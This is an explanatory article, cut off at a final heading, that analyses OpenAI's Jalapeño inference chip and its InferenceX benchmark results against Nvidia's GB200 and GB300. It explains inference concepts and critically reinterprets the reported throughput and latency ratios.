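# OpenAI's Jalapeño inference chip and its Hot Chips 2026 results against Nvidia's GB300

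## What did OpenAI announce, and what does an inference chip do?

Jalapeño is the first chip that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has designed for itself. It is built for inference, which means running a trained language model to answer requests. OpenAI trains new models on other hardware. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, and his colleagues Ravi Narayanaswami and Chris Leary presented the design and its first benchmark results at Hot Chips on 25 August 2026. Hot Chips is a yearly conference where chip makers describe new processors. Their talk was titled "You Can Just Build Things … Chips" (Hot Chips, 2026).

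OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), published the same day, compares the chip with Nvidia systems on three openly available models. Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput. Its end-to-end latency, the time from sending a request to receiving the last piece of the answer, was 1.7 to 3.6 times lower. The Nvidia system was the GB200 for GPT-OSS 120B, the smallest of the three models, and the newer GB300 for DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. Against the GB300 alone, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.7 times as much work per watt, and its latency was 3.4 to 3.6 times lower.

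All the Jalapeño numbers come from OpenAI. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who write for SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the benchmark, report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that they watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run their full set of tests. OpenAI plans to begin deploying the chip in its own infrastructure by the end of 2026 and, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, has no plans to offer it to anyone else.

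OpenAI designed Jalapeño's architecture around its own models and serving software. When it unveiled the chip in June, OpenAI (2026) credited the chip company Broadcom with the networking and the silicon implementation, which turns the architecture into circuits that a factory can make. It credited the electronics manufacturer Celestica with the boards and racks.

### One request, from prompt to last token

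A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, each a word or part of one. If a user pastes in a long contract and asks for a summary, software splits the text into perhaps 8,000 tokens and sends them to the chips that hold the model.

The first phase is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once. A model has dozens of layers, and in each one an operation called attention relates every token to the tokens before it. For attention, each layer computes two short lists of numbers per token, a "key" and a "value". The system stores these lists in the KV cache because attention uses them again for every later token. During prefill, the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens, so the speed of its arithmetic units usually limits how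 fast this phase runs.

Prefill ends with the first token of the answer. Decode produces the rest one at a time, because the model cannot compute a token until it has the one before. At each step, the chip runs the newest token through all the model's layers, reads the KV cache for all earlier tokens, and adds one entry to the cache. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

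Decode has to reread the weights on each turn of this loop because the fast memory on the processor holds only a small part of a large model. The weights of each layer displace those of the layer before. The full set is stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and has to be transferred to the processor again for each token. Some designs keep all the weights in on-processor memory, but they need a great many processors to do it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the number at about 576 for one such design, made by the company Groq, to serve a model with 70 billion weights.

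Their figures also give a rough estimate of how long the rereading takes. Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Nvidia's B200 processor reads 8 terabytes per second from its memory. One pass over the weights therefore takes 17.5 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 57 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token, one multiplication and one addition per weight, would take the same processor about 0.06 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle for most of the pass. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, supports this with simulations in which removing half the cores of an older Nvidia processor, the H100, slowed decode by only 22%.

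The KV cache adds to the traffic. Patel and Singh give its size for one user as

KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

where the first 2 stands for key and value and the last for two bytes per number. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, which comes to about 0.33 megabytes per token. At 4,000 tokens of context the cache is a modest 1.3 gigabytes. At 128,000 tokens it is 43 gigabytes, nearly a third of the size of the weights, and the chip has to read all of it for each new token.

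Moving data takes energy as well as time. Patel and Singh cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from memory outside the processor, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on them. These figures are for an old manufacturing process and ordinary memory chips, so they don't apply directly to HBM, but the gap is wide enough to explain why designers who want more work per watt start by reducing data movement.

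Prefill and decode thus strain different parts of the hardware. Many operators run them on separate groups of chips and send the KV cache from one group to the other over the network. OpenAI chose to run both phases on the same Jalapeño chips and leave the cache in place.

### Throughput and latency

The simplest way to keep the arithmetic units from sitting idle is to serve many users together. In a batch, the chip fetches each weight once and applies it to the newest token of every user. But each user has a separate KV cache, as imec's *What is your GPU* points out. Each step of the loop therefore takes longer as more users join the batch, and everyone in the batch waits for the step to finish.

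The usual measures of serving speed describe this trade from different sides:

- **Throughput** is the number of tokens per second that the system handles for all users together. Many benchmarks count output tokens only. OpenAI's headline figure is mixed throughput, which counts prompt tokens too.
- **Time to first token** is the wait between sending the request and seeing the answer begin. It consists mostly of prefill and any queueing.
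- **Time between tokens** is the delay from one output token to the next for one user. Its inverse is that user's speed in tokens per second.
- **End-to-end latency** is the wait until the last token, roughly the time to first token plus the number of output tokens times the time between them.

For example, a hypothetical chip might read 10 terabytes per second and hold a model with 100 gigabytes of weights. Each user has a KV cache of 2 gigabytes, prefill takes half a second, and every answer is 1,000 tokens long. With one user, each decode step reads 102 gigabytes and takes about 10 milliseconds. With 50 users, each step reads 100 gigabytes of weights and 100 gigabytes of caches, which takes 20 milliseconds. The table omits the time that 50 prompts would spend queueing for prefill, and it measures throughput in output tokens during decode.

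| | One user | 50 users in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Time between tokens | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| Speed for each user | 100 tokens/s | 50 tokens/s |
| End-to-end latency | about 10.5 s | about 20.5 s |
| Throughput of the chip | 100 tokens/s | 2,500 tokens/s |

When users share the chip, each waits about twice as long, but the chip produces 25 times as many tokens. Memory traffic per token falls from 102 gigabytes to 4, which also saves much of the energy used per token. Sharing slows each user less when contexts are shorter. Fergus Finn's *Inference Arithmetic* gives a worked estimate for 64 users whose caches together add only 16 gigabytes to 69 gigabytes of weights, so sharing lengthens each step by less than a quarter. Finn adds that real systems reach 20 to 50% of the throughput such estimates predict.

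All three models in OpenAI's test are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. When the chip serves fifty users at once, their tokens need many different experts, so it reads far more weights per step than it would for one user, and each expert serves only some of the fifty.

A chip has no single speed, because its operator can choose the batch size, or how many requests it processes together. Small batches give quick answers but waste most of the chip's capacity, so an operator can lower the cost per token by accepting slower answers in larger batches. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models this choice as a Pareto frontier, the set of settings at which an operator can't raise the speed for each user without raising the cost per token. A fair comparison of two chips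 must cover the whole frontier. OpenAI's two headline ratios come from opposite ends of it. The work-per-watt ratio describes peak throughput, with many users on the system, while the latencies are for lightly loaded systems. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño finished an answer of roughly 1,000 tokens in 1.65 seconds, which is possible only if it runs close to its shortest time between tokens, 1.43 milliseconds.

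In the talk, OpenAI said it designed the chip for time to last token and tokens per joule, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Time to last token is end-to-end latency, and tokens per joule equals tokens per second per watt, since a watt is one joule per second. Time to first token is a weaker guide than it once was to how long a user waits, because many current models write a long chain of reasoning before the visible answer, and all of that reasoning is decode. Software agents, which use a model's output to decide on their next action, often need the complete output before they can continue.

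### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. A small, fast draft model proposes the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The check takes little longer than producing a single token, because the chip reads the weights from memory only once. In the simplest version, the system compares each proposed token with the large model's own choice at that position, keeps the proposals up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the large model's choice and discards the rest. ServeTheHome describes a slide on which seven draft turns and one pass of the large model yield up to eight tokens, made up of seven accepted proposals and one more from the large model. The gain depends on how often the proposals are right. Wrong proposals waste time but do not degrade the text, since the method preserves the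 large model's output distribution. Shan and colleagues estimate that speculative decoding cuts the cost per token by a factor of about three to five, so a benchmark that allowed it on only one side would be hard to interpret without a clear label. Runs with speculative decoding are usually labeled multi-token prediction (MTP), and runs without it single-token prediction (STP). OpenAI's charts for the headline comparison are labeled STP.

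### GPUs, custom chips and the two Nvidia systems

Nvidia's processors are graphics processing units (GPUs). They perform thousands of calculations in parallel, which suited computer graphics and later neural networks. A GPU can run almost any parallel program, including training, and programmers have spent years building libraries for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of revenue from AI processors.

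An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, gives up some of that flexibility to do a narrower range of work more efficiently. Google's TPU and Jalapeño are both ASICs. Large chips designed only for inference are recent. In January, Ma and Patterson (2026) wrote in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that nobody had designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference, and that earlier inference versions were scaled-down training systems. In August, Google presented separate TPUs for training and for serving in the same Hot Chips session as OpenAI. Within inference, Jalapeño is fairly general. Shan and colleagues reject the common description of it as a chip for OpenAI's models only, and two of the three models in the published test come from other companies.

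Comparisons between such processors usually use the package as the unit. A package is the component mounted on a circuit board. It contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, and in large AI processors it also contains stacks of HBM. Jalapeño's package has one large compute die, a smaller die for communication with other chips, and 216 gibibytes of HBM4, the newest generation of this memory. Kimi K2.5's trillion weights fill about 500 gigabytes even at four bits each, more than twice that capacity. Large models therefore run on several packages, and the delay in passing messages between them adds to the time between tokens.

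The GB200 and GB300 both belong to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before Rubin, which Nvidia presented at Hot Chips a day before OpenAI's talk. The B200, the GPU in the GB200, joins two compute dies in one package with 192 gigabytes of HBM. The G in GB200 stands for Grace, the Nvidia central processor that shares a board with two of these GPUs. The GB300 pairs Grace with Blackwell Ultra, a later version of the GPU, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Says Its Jalapeno Chip Beats Nvidia GB300*. The Nvidia power ratings in OpenAI's comparison are for one GPU package, not the whole board: 1,200 watts for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300, compared with 700 for Jalapeño. OpenAI calculated work per watt by dividing throughput by these published ratings rather than measured power consumption.

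## How does the InferenceX benchmark compare two chips?

OpenAI took its measurements with InferenceX, a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. It sends artificial requests to a working inference system and times the answers, so it tests the chips together with the links between them and the software that schedules requests and runs the model. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) explains that this software improves so fast that a one-off test is soon out of date. In one example from SemiAnalysis' *Throughput*, a software update raised output on the same 16 B200 chips from 508 to 907 tokens per second per chip.

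At first, SemiAnalysis reran all its tests every night. According to its *About InferenceX*, it now reruns a test when the hardware or software configuration changes, and it publishes the script and log behind each point on its charts.

### From a request shape to a curve

Each test starts with a choice of model and number format. Chen and colleagues chose DeepSeek's large model and GPT-OSS 120B because they judged these the closest public stand-ins for OpenAI's large and small models. The number format sets how many bits each weight uses. OpenAI's charts for DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 specify MXFP4, a four-bit format in which each small group of numbers shares a scale. A chip that reads four-bit weights moves about half as much data as one that reads eight-bit weights, so a fair test uses the same precision on both chips.

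The request shape is the number of tokens in the prompt and in the answer. The original benchmark had three shapes: 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out for chat, 1,024 in and 8,192 out for reasoning, and 8,192 in and 1,024 out for summarizing a document. OpenAI used the summarizing shape (8k/1k). The prompts are random sequences, so the system can't save work by reusing the KV cache of an earlier request. Prompt lengths vary between 80 and 100% of the stated figure, which is probably why OpenAI's charts use the word "nominal".

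The tester then sets the concurrency, the number of requests in progress at once. Whenever one request finishes, the test program sends another, so the load stays constant. At each level (4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) the program records how many tokens the system processes per second and how fast each user receives them. The tester repeats the series with the model split across different numbers of chips. Together, more chips can read the weights faster, but they also spend more time exchanging messages.

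Each run gives one point on a chart, with speed per user on the horizontal axis and throughput per chip on the vertical. No operator would choose a point that is worse than another on both axes. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier, which slopes down from heavily loaded runs at the upper left to lightly loaded runs at the lower right.

### Reading three points on the frontier

The table illustrates the curve with three results from December 2025 for the GB200 running DeepSeek R1 in a four-bit format, with the 8k/1k shape and no speculative decoding. The results are listed in *Calculating Watt-hours per query from InferenceMAX results*, by the GitHub user asb. The last column is an estimate based on the number of requests completed per second, which is the number in progress divided by the latency, and on roughly 8,300 tokens per request, or 90% of the nominal total.

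| Requests in progress | Chips | Speed per user | End-to-end latency | Mixed throughput per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 28 | 94.0 tokens/s | 10.8 s | about 1,300 tokens/s |
| 538 | 48 | 58.8 tokens/s | 17.5 s | about 5,300 tokens/s |
| 2,150 | 28 | 19.6 tokens/s | 53.2 s | about 12,000 tokens/s |

Moving from the top row to the middle row reduces each user's speed by 37% and gives the operator four times as many tokens from each chip. Moving from the middle row to the bottom row reduces each user's speed by two thirds and slightly more than doubles throughput. A chat service might choose the middle row, while a company that processes documents overnight would choose the bottom row. The *fast modes* that some AI providers sell at a higher price are also points on such a curve. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) explains that they require smaller batches but no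 special hardware.

The frontier leaves out a point from the same results, where spreading the model across eight B200 chips instead of four lowered both the speed for each user and the throughput per chip. With four chips and 32 requests, each user got 41.3 tokens per second and each chip processed about 2,900 tokens per second. With eight chips and 64 requests, those figures fell to 38.9 and about 2,600.

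Speed per user doesn't include the wait for the first token. In two other GB200 runs, both on 72 chips, each user received about 47 tokens per second once output began. The whole answer took 33.8 seconds with 2,048 requests in progress and 123.6 seconds with 8,192, and nearly all the extra time passed before the first token appeared. The slower run still looks slightly better on a chart of throughput against speed per user, because its throughput per chip is about 9% higher. SemiAnalysis therefore also reports time to first token, and has added a measure that divides the number of output tokens by end-to-end latency.

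### Why the lead can change along the curve

Throughput with many users depends on arithmetic speed and on how many KV caches fit in memory, while the speed of the memory and of the links between chips matters most with one user. A system with plenty of memory but slow links could therefore lead when serving many users and fall behind when serving one.

Software can have the same effect on identical chips. In October 2025, Chen and colleagues compared two systems built around Nvidia's B200 processor, the 72-chip GB200 rack and an ordinary eight-chip server, on DeepSeek R1 with long prompts. The rack produced tokens more cheaply at speeds below about 90 tokens per second per user, and the server did so at higher speeds. In a related test with eight-bit weights, they noted that Nvidia's engineers had only had time to tune the rack for speeds of around 30 tokens per second.

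Even when one chip leads at every speed, the size of its lead can vary greatly. Chen and colleagues found that on GPT-OSS 120B, the B200 processed about three times as many tokens per megawatt as the older H100 at one speed, and seven times as many at a higher speed of around 180 tokens per second per user. A company could accurately advertise either ratio, so a ratio between two chips means little without the speed per user at which it was measured.

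### The four quantities in OpenAI's results

OpenAI summarizes each pair of curves with four numbers. Three come from a single system's results, and the fourth requires results from both systems. The table gives those three for the GB200 example, as if the example's three rows were the whole curve.

| Quantity | How to find it | GB200 example |
|---|---|---|
| Peak mixed throughput per kilowatt | Take the highest throughput per chip at any load and divide by the chip's rated power | 12,000 ÷ 1.2 kW = 10,000 tokens/s per kW |
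| Lowest end-to-end latency | Take the shortest time to a complete answer at any load | 10.8 s |
| Lowest time between tokens | Take the highest speed per user and invert it | 1 ÷ 94.0 = 10.6 ms |
| Throughput at the rival's previous best time between tokens | Find the rival's highest speed per user, then compare both systems' throughput per kilowatt at that speed | GB200 as the rival: 1,300 ÷ 1.2 kW = about 1,100 tokens/s per kW |

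OpenAI uses the term "mixed", while InferenceX reports input, output and total tokens. A sample record in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX API reference* lists 5.3 joules per output token and 2.65 joules per total token for requests with 1,024 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens. The second figure is exactly half the first, so the total must include both input and output tokens. *Analyzing Results*, the documentation for a separate benchmarking tool called srtctl, defines total throughput the same way.

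In the 8k/1k test, mixed throughput counts prompt and output tokens together, and about eight of every nine are prompt tokens. A chip with a mixed throughput of 9,000 tokens per second therefore generates about 1,000 output tokens per second. This has little effect on the ratio between two chips, because both process the same mixture, but it means OpenAI's figures are not directly comparable with those from a benchmark that counts only output tokens.

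InferenceX's own power measure, tokens per megawatt, includes the power for cooling and electrical losses in the data center, according to SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt*. OpenAI's figures are per kilowatt of rated chip power only, so the two measures aren't interchangeable.

The largest ratios by far come from comparing throughput at the rival's previous best time between tokens. Suppose a chip has the same rated power as the GB200 and the same throughput in each of the three rows, but gives every user 1.6 times the speed. Its peak throughput is no higher than the GB200's. But at 94 tokens per second per user, the GB200's top speed, the chip is at its middle point and processes 5,300 tokens per second per chip, about four times the GB200's 1,300. The ratio is even larger if the rival's fastest point was measured with very few users on the system, because its throughput there is close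 to zero. OpenAI's ratios at the rival's previous best time between tokens range from about 54 to 104, while the same curves give ratios of 1.5 to 1.9 at peak throughput.

These large ratios matter to an operator who wants to serve many people at a speed that the older system could offer to only a few, but they don't describe the saving for one who accepts slower answers. The peak ratio has the opposite weakness, because each system runs at whatever speed per user suits it best. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* recommends comparing throughput at the same speed per user, chosen to fit the product. OpenAI also published the full frontiers, which allow such a comparison at ordinary speeds.

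### From fixed requests to AgentX

The benchmark has expanded as companies have changed how they serve models. SemiAnalysis had released a second version by February 2026. *InferenceX v2* describes tests on close to 1,000 GPUs, including the GB300, and wider coverage of two techniques for large models: running prefill and decode on separate chips, and spreading a model's experts over many chips. The test requests were still independent of one another.

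Coding agents produce very different traffic. An agent reads files, runs a program, checks the result and calls the model again, often dozens of times in one session. Each call repeats the whole history and adds a little to it. On 24 August 2026, the day before OpenAI published its results, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, introduced a test based on such sessions. They also kept the fixed shapes because they show the basic performance of chips and kernels without the complications of agent traffic.

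AgentX replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*. The recordings keep the length and timing of each request and mark which parts of a prompt repeat earlier ones, but contain no text or code. AgentX fills the prompts with synthetic tokens that repeat in the same places. It also reproduces the pauses while the agent used its tools, and the points where an agent started subagents (helper agents) and waited for them to finish.

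Three parts of a serving system that hardly matter in the 8k/1k test become important here:

- **Prefix caching** means keeping the KV cache of a conversation so that the next call can reuse it. In an illustration in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*, a late request takes 234,900 tokens from the cache and needs prefill for only 1,600.
- **Routing** decides which chips handle a request. If a call goes to chips that don't hold its history, they have to process everything again. In one GB200 setup that Quilici and colleagues tested, requests found 28.8% of their prompt tokens in the cache, when perfect reuse would have given 96%.
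- **Cache management** decides what to keep in HBM, what to move to the server's ordinary memory and what to delete. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the B300 had 50% more HBM than the B200 and found 91% of prompt tokens there while serving 384 agents. The B200 found 73% with 196 agents, and fetched nearly 20% from ordinary memory.

A run begins partway through the recorded sessions, with the caches already filled, and SemiAnalysis measures only the next hour. Concurrency now means the number of active agents. Each agent waits for the answers it depends on before sending its next request, so a faster system gets further through its sessions and may receive a slightly different mix of requests.

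The main chart plots output tokens per second per chip against a conservative measure of speed per user, based on the 90th-percentile time between tokens. Time to first token appears alongside it. Counting only output tokens makes sense for this traffic because the answer makes up just 0.3% of the tokens in a request of median length, so a count that included the prompt would mostly measure how much of it the system had reused. Since synthetic text would distort speculative decoding, SemiAnalysis fixes the number of accepted draft tokens at values measured on coding tasks. AgentX does not measure the quality of the agent's code.

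The change in traffic can alter the ranking. For the model MiniMax M3, Quilici and colleagues found that ordinary B200 and B300 servers delivered more throughput for their cost than Nvidia's 72-chip racks, partly because the software routing requests across a rack had to track so many long conversations that it could become the bottleneck. Shan and colleagues prefer AgentX for comparing chips, though they had seen no AgentX results for Jalapeño when they wrote about the chip. SemiAnalysis has begun to retire the 8k/1k test for some models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

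## What were the results for each model?

OpenAI ran InferenceX on three models. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI used its own openly available model, GPT-OSS 120B, to find the limits of latency. It chose DeepSeek R1 as a good case for speculative decoding, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to show how the system scales across many chips. The results below are from the appendix to OpenAI's announcement, with Jalapeño's figure first in each pair. All are for the 8k/1k shape, without speculative decoding on either side.

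| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 670B | Kimi K2.5 1T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia system | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Peak mixed throughput per kilowatt (tokens/s) | 85,448 vs. 44,960 (1.9×) | 19,641 vs. 11,781 (1.7×) | 18,195 vs. 11,862 (1.5×) |
| Lowest end-to-end latency | 1.03 vs. 1.80 s (1.7×) | 1.65 vs. 5.99 s (3.6×) | 1.56 vs. 5.31 s (3.4×) |
| Lowest time between tokens | 0.69 vs. 1.87 ms (2.7×) | 1.43 vs. 5.90 ms (4.1×) | 1.44 vs. 5.48 ms (3.8×) |
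| The same, as speed per user (tokens/s) | 1,459 vs. 535 | 700 vs. 169 | 694 vs. 182 |
| Throughput per kilowatt at the Nvidia system's top speed per user (tokens/s) | 22,935 vs. 427 (53.7×) | 12,258 vs. 118 (104.3×) | 6,744 vs. 120 (56.1×) |

The ratios are OpenAI's. Some differ slightly from what the printed figures give, presumably because OpenAI divided before rounding.

Jalapeño's peak throughput on GPT-OSS is more than four times its throughput on DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek and Kimi run at nearly the same speed, even though Kimi is about 50% larger. In a mixture-of-experts model, throughput depends more on the number of weights used for each token than on the total. GPT-OSS uses about 5 billion weights per token, DeepSeek R1 about 37 billion and Kimi K2.5 about 32 billion.

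### The range against the GB300 alone

Leaving out GPT-OSS, the only model that ran against the older GB200, changes the ranges as follows:

| | All three models | GB300 only |
|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput per kilowatt | 1.5 to 1.9× | 1.5 to 1.7× |
| End-to-end latency | 1.7 to 3.6× lower | 3.4 to 3.6× lower |
| Time between tokens | 2.7 to 4.1× lower | 3.8 to 4.1× lower |

The combined ranges therefore overstate Jalapeño's greatest efficiency lead over the GB300 and understate its smallest latency lead. The coverage makes this easy to miss. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* names only the GB300 in its headline and summary. Sarah Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, written for OpenAI on the day of the announcement, used GPT-OSS 120B to describe the results, though it was the one model not compared with the GB300.

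TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* points out that OpenAI published no GPT-OSS result for the GB300. A GB300 run would probably have narrowed the lead of 1.9, because the GB300 does four-bit arithmetic faster than the GB200. It might have changed the latency less, since both Nvidia processors read their memory at 8 terabytes per second. But OpenAI changed both the model and the Nvidia chip between comparisons, so the published figures can't separate their effects.

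OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño's advantage widened further in internal tests on OpenAI's own frontier models, and suggests that the architecture becomes more valuable as workloads grow. It has not published those results, and the public ones don't show this pattern. All four of Jalapeño's ratios against the GB300 are smaller on Kimi K2.5 than on DeepSeek R1, which is the smaller model. Kimi doesn't have the largest ratio of the three models on any of the four measures, although ServeTheHome describes it as having the largest relative gap. Two models are too few to establish a trend in either direction, especially when the larger one uses slightly fewer weights per token.

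### Throughput per package

Dividing by rated power helps a chip with a low rating. Multiplying by the same rating recovers the throughput of one package:

throughput per package = throughput per kilowatt × rated power in kilowatts

For DeepSeek R1 this gives 19,641 × 0.7 = 13,749 tokens per second for Jalapeño and 11,781 × 1.4 = 16,493 for the GB300.

| Model | Jalapeño (tokens/s per package) | Nvidia (tokens/s per package) | Higher peak |
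|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59,814 | 53,952 (GB200) | Jalapeño by 11% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13,749 | 16,493 (GB300) | GB300 by 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12,737 | 16,607 (GB300) | GB300 by 30% |

At about 8,300 tokens per request, the DeepSeek figures work out to 1.7 completed requests per second on one Jalapeño and 2.0 on one GB300. Two Jalapeños, which together have the same power rating as one GB300, complete 3.3 requests per second.

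TechRadar puts the GB300's lead per package at 20 to 25%. The lower figure matches DeepSeek R1, but on Kimi K2.5 the GB300 processes 30% more tokens per package than Jalapeño. TechRadar may have measured the gap relative to the GB300 instead, since Jalapeño processes 23% fewer tokens on Kimi. TechRadar also overstates the results by calling the GB300 much more powerful "in all tests". The GB300 took part in two of the three tests, and its lead per package applies to peak throughput. At high speeds per user, Jalapeño is far ahead per package too.

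The GB300's lead at peak is roughly in line with the chips' specifications. Most tokens in this test are prompt tokens, so arithmetic speed matters a lot. Tom's Hardware's Hot Chips report lists 15 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) of four-bit arithmetic for the GPU in the GB300 and 13.4 for Jalapeño, a difference of 12%. Shan and colleagues say the 13.4 figure is for a later revision than the one OpenAI tested, so the gap may have been wider during the test.

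TechRadar sees some cherry-picking in OpenAI's decision to report results per kilowatt. OpenAI does prefer the measure that suits its chip, but so does Nvidia, which published an article called *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*. Comparing results per package is also arbitrary, because a GB300 package contains two large compute dies and a Jalapeño package contains one. Per die, Jalapeño would lead on all three models. Results per package matter to a buyer who pays for each package or has limited room for them. Throughput per kilowatt is a better guide for a company whose data centers are short of electricity, as Shan and colleagues say OpenAI's are, provided the rated power is close to what the chips actually use.

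### From time between tokens to the whole answer

The time between tokens largely determines the latency results. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño takes 1.43 seconds to decode 1,000 tokens at 1.43 milliseconds each, while the GB300 takes 5.90 seconds at 5.90 milliseconds each. OpenAI reports 1.65 and 5.99 seconds for the complete requests, so decoding accounts for nearly all of the 4.3-second difference.

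The remaining times, 0.22 seconds for Jalapeño and 0.09 seconds for the GB300, are not reliable estimates of how long each system spends on prefill. By the same calculation, the GB200 on GPT-OSS and the GB300 on Kimi K2.5 would take longer to decode 1,000 tokens than they took to complete the whole request.

| Model and system | Decode time for 1,000 tokens | Reported latency | Time left over if answers average 922 tokens |
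|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, Jalapeño | 0.69 s | 1.03 s | 0.39 s |
| GPT-OSS, GB200 | 1.87 s | 1.80 s | 0.08 s |
| DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño | 1.43 s | 1.65 s | 0.33 s |
| DeepSeek R1, GB300 | 5.90 s | 5.99 s | 0.55 s |
| Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño | 1.44 s | 1.56 s | 0.23 s |
| Kimi K2.5, GB300 | 5.48 s | 5.31 s | 0.26 s |

This is probably because the answers were shorter than the nominal length. If their lengths varied in the same way as the prompts, between 80 and 100% of 1,024 tokens, the average was about 922. The last column uses that figure and assumes each system's lowest latency and lowest time between tokens come from the same run. The GB300 then has more time left over than Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1, which reverses the order. Changing the assumed length by 8% is enough to reverse it, so the appendix can't show which system has the faster prefill on that model.

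The result is clearer for GPT-OSS. The average answer can be at most about 960 tokens long to fit the GB200's latency. Even at that length, Jalapeño spends more than a third of its 1.03 seconds on something other than decode, so its 2.7-times lead in time between tokens shrinks to 1.7 times for the whole request. When decode is this fast, prefill and other fixed delays make up a large part of the wait, and speeding up decode further would do little to shorten them. Longer answers would therefore bring the latency ratios closer to the ratios for time between tokens, while longer prompts would move them further away.

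OpenAI also claims that Jalapeño delivered "2.1 to 4.1 times higher performance" on highly interactive workloads, but it doesn't define the measure. The 4.1 matches the ratio for time between tokens on DeepSeek R1, but the lowest such ratio in the appendix is 2.7, on GPT-OSS. The closest published figure to 2.1 comes from an additional DeepSeek run in which only the GB300 used speculative decoding. ServeTheHome reports that Jalapeño's end-to-end latency was 2.2 times lower in that run, and its time between tokens may have been 2.1 times lower, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that its 2.1 figure comes from this run.

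### Where the ratios of 54 to 104 come from

DeepSeek R1 has the largest of the high ratios in the bottom row of the results table. At 169 tokens per second per user, the GB300's top speed, Jalapeño processed 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt and the GB300 processed 118.

The GB300 can serve very few users at that speed. It processes 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, or 165 per package. A request of about 8,300 tokens that finishes in 5.99 seconds requires nearly 1,400 tokens per second, so each request occupies more than eight packages. Jalapeño is well below its top speed of 700 tokens per second at this point and can share its capacity among many users. It processes about 8,600 tokens per second per package, enough for roughly six requests at a time.

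Comparing each system with its own peak makes the pattern easier to see:

| Model | Speed per user (tokens/s) | Nvidia system's share of its own peak throughput | Jalapeño's share of its own peak throughput | OpenAI's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 535 | 0.9% | 27% | 53.7× |
| DeepSeek R1 | 169 | 1.0% | 62% | 104.3× |
| Kimi K2.5 | 182 | 1.0% | 37% | 56.1× |

In all three cases, the Nvidia system runs at about 1% of its peak throughput. Shan and colleagues confirm that the GB200's figure for GPT-OSS comes from a run with a single request in progress. The ratio for DeepSeek R1 is almost twice the one for Kimi K2.5, mainly because Jalapeño keeps 62% of its peak throughput on DeepSeek and only 37% on Kimi, while the GB300 keeps a similarly small share on both.

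Jalapeño's lead is much smaller at more ordinary speeds. Shan and colleagues write that on Kimi K2.5, it reaches more than nine times the performance of the next best chip at 100 tokens per second per user. They don't name the measure, but it is probably throughput per megawatt, which they use elsewhere. If so, Jalapeño's lead on this model grows from 1.5 times at peak throughput to about 9 times at 100 tokens per second per user and 56 times at 182. The ninefold lead is arguably a more useful result than either of the figures OpenAI highlighted, because many services would want to run at that speed.

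The largest ratios are also fragile, because they depend on a single point at the end of the rival's curve, which better software can move. NVIDIA's *Pushing Latency Boundaries* describes how the company's engineers raised DeepSeek R1's single-user speed on eight B200 processors from 67 to 368 tokens per second. The higher figure is more than twice the GB300's 169, although it relied on speculative decoding and prompts of only about 1,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a more recent case, a program called TileRT that combines all the steps of decode into one continuously running kernel. With the 744-billion-weight model GLM-5, TileRT reached up to 500 tokens per second per user on a single B200 server, about three times the speed of a GB300 rack with conventional serving software.

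Neither result applies directly to OpenAI's test, and both speeds are below the 700 tokens per second that Jalapeño reached on DeepSeek R1. But if similar software let the GB300 serve even ten users at 169 tokens per second with the hardware that now serves one, the ratio of 104 would fall to about 10, while the lead at peak throughput would stay at 1.7.

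## Did the test conditions favour Jalapeño?

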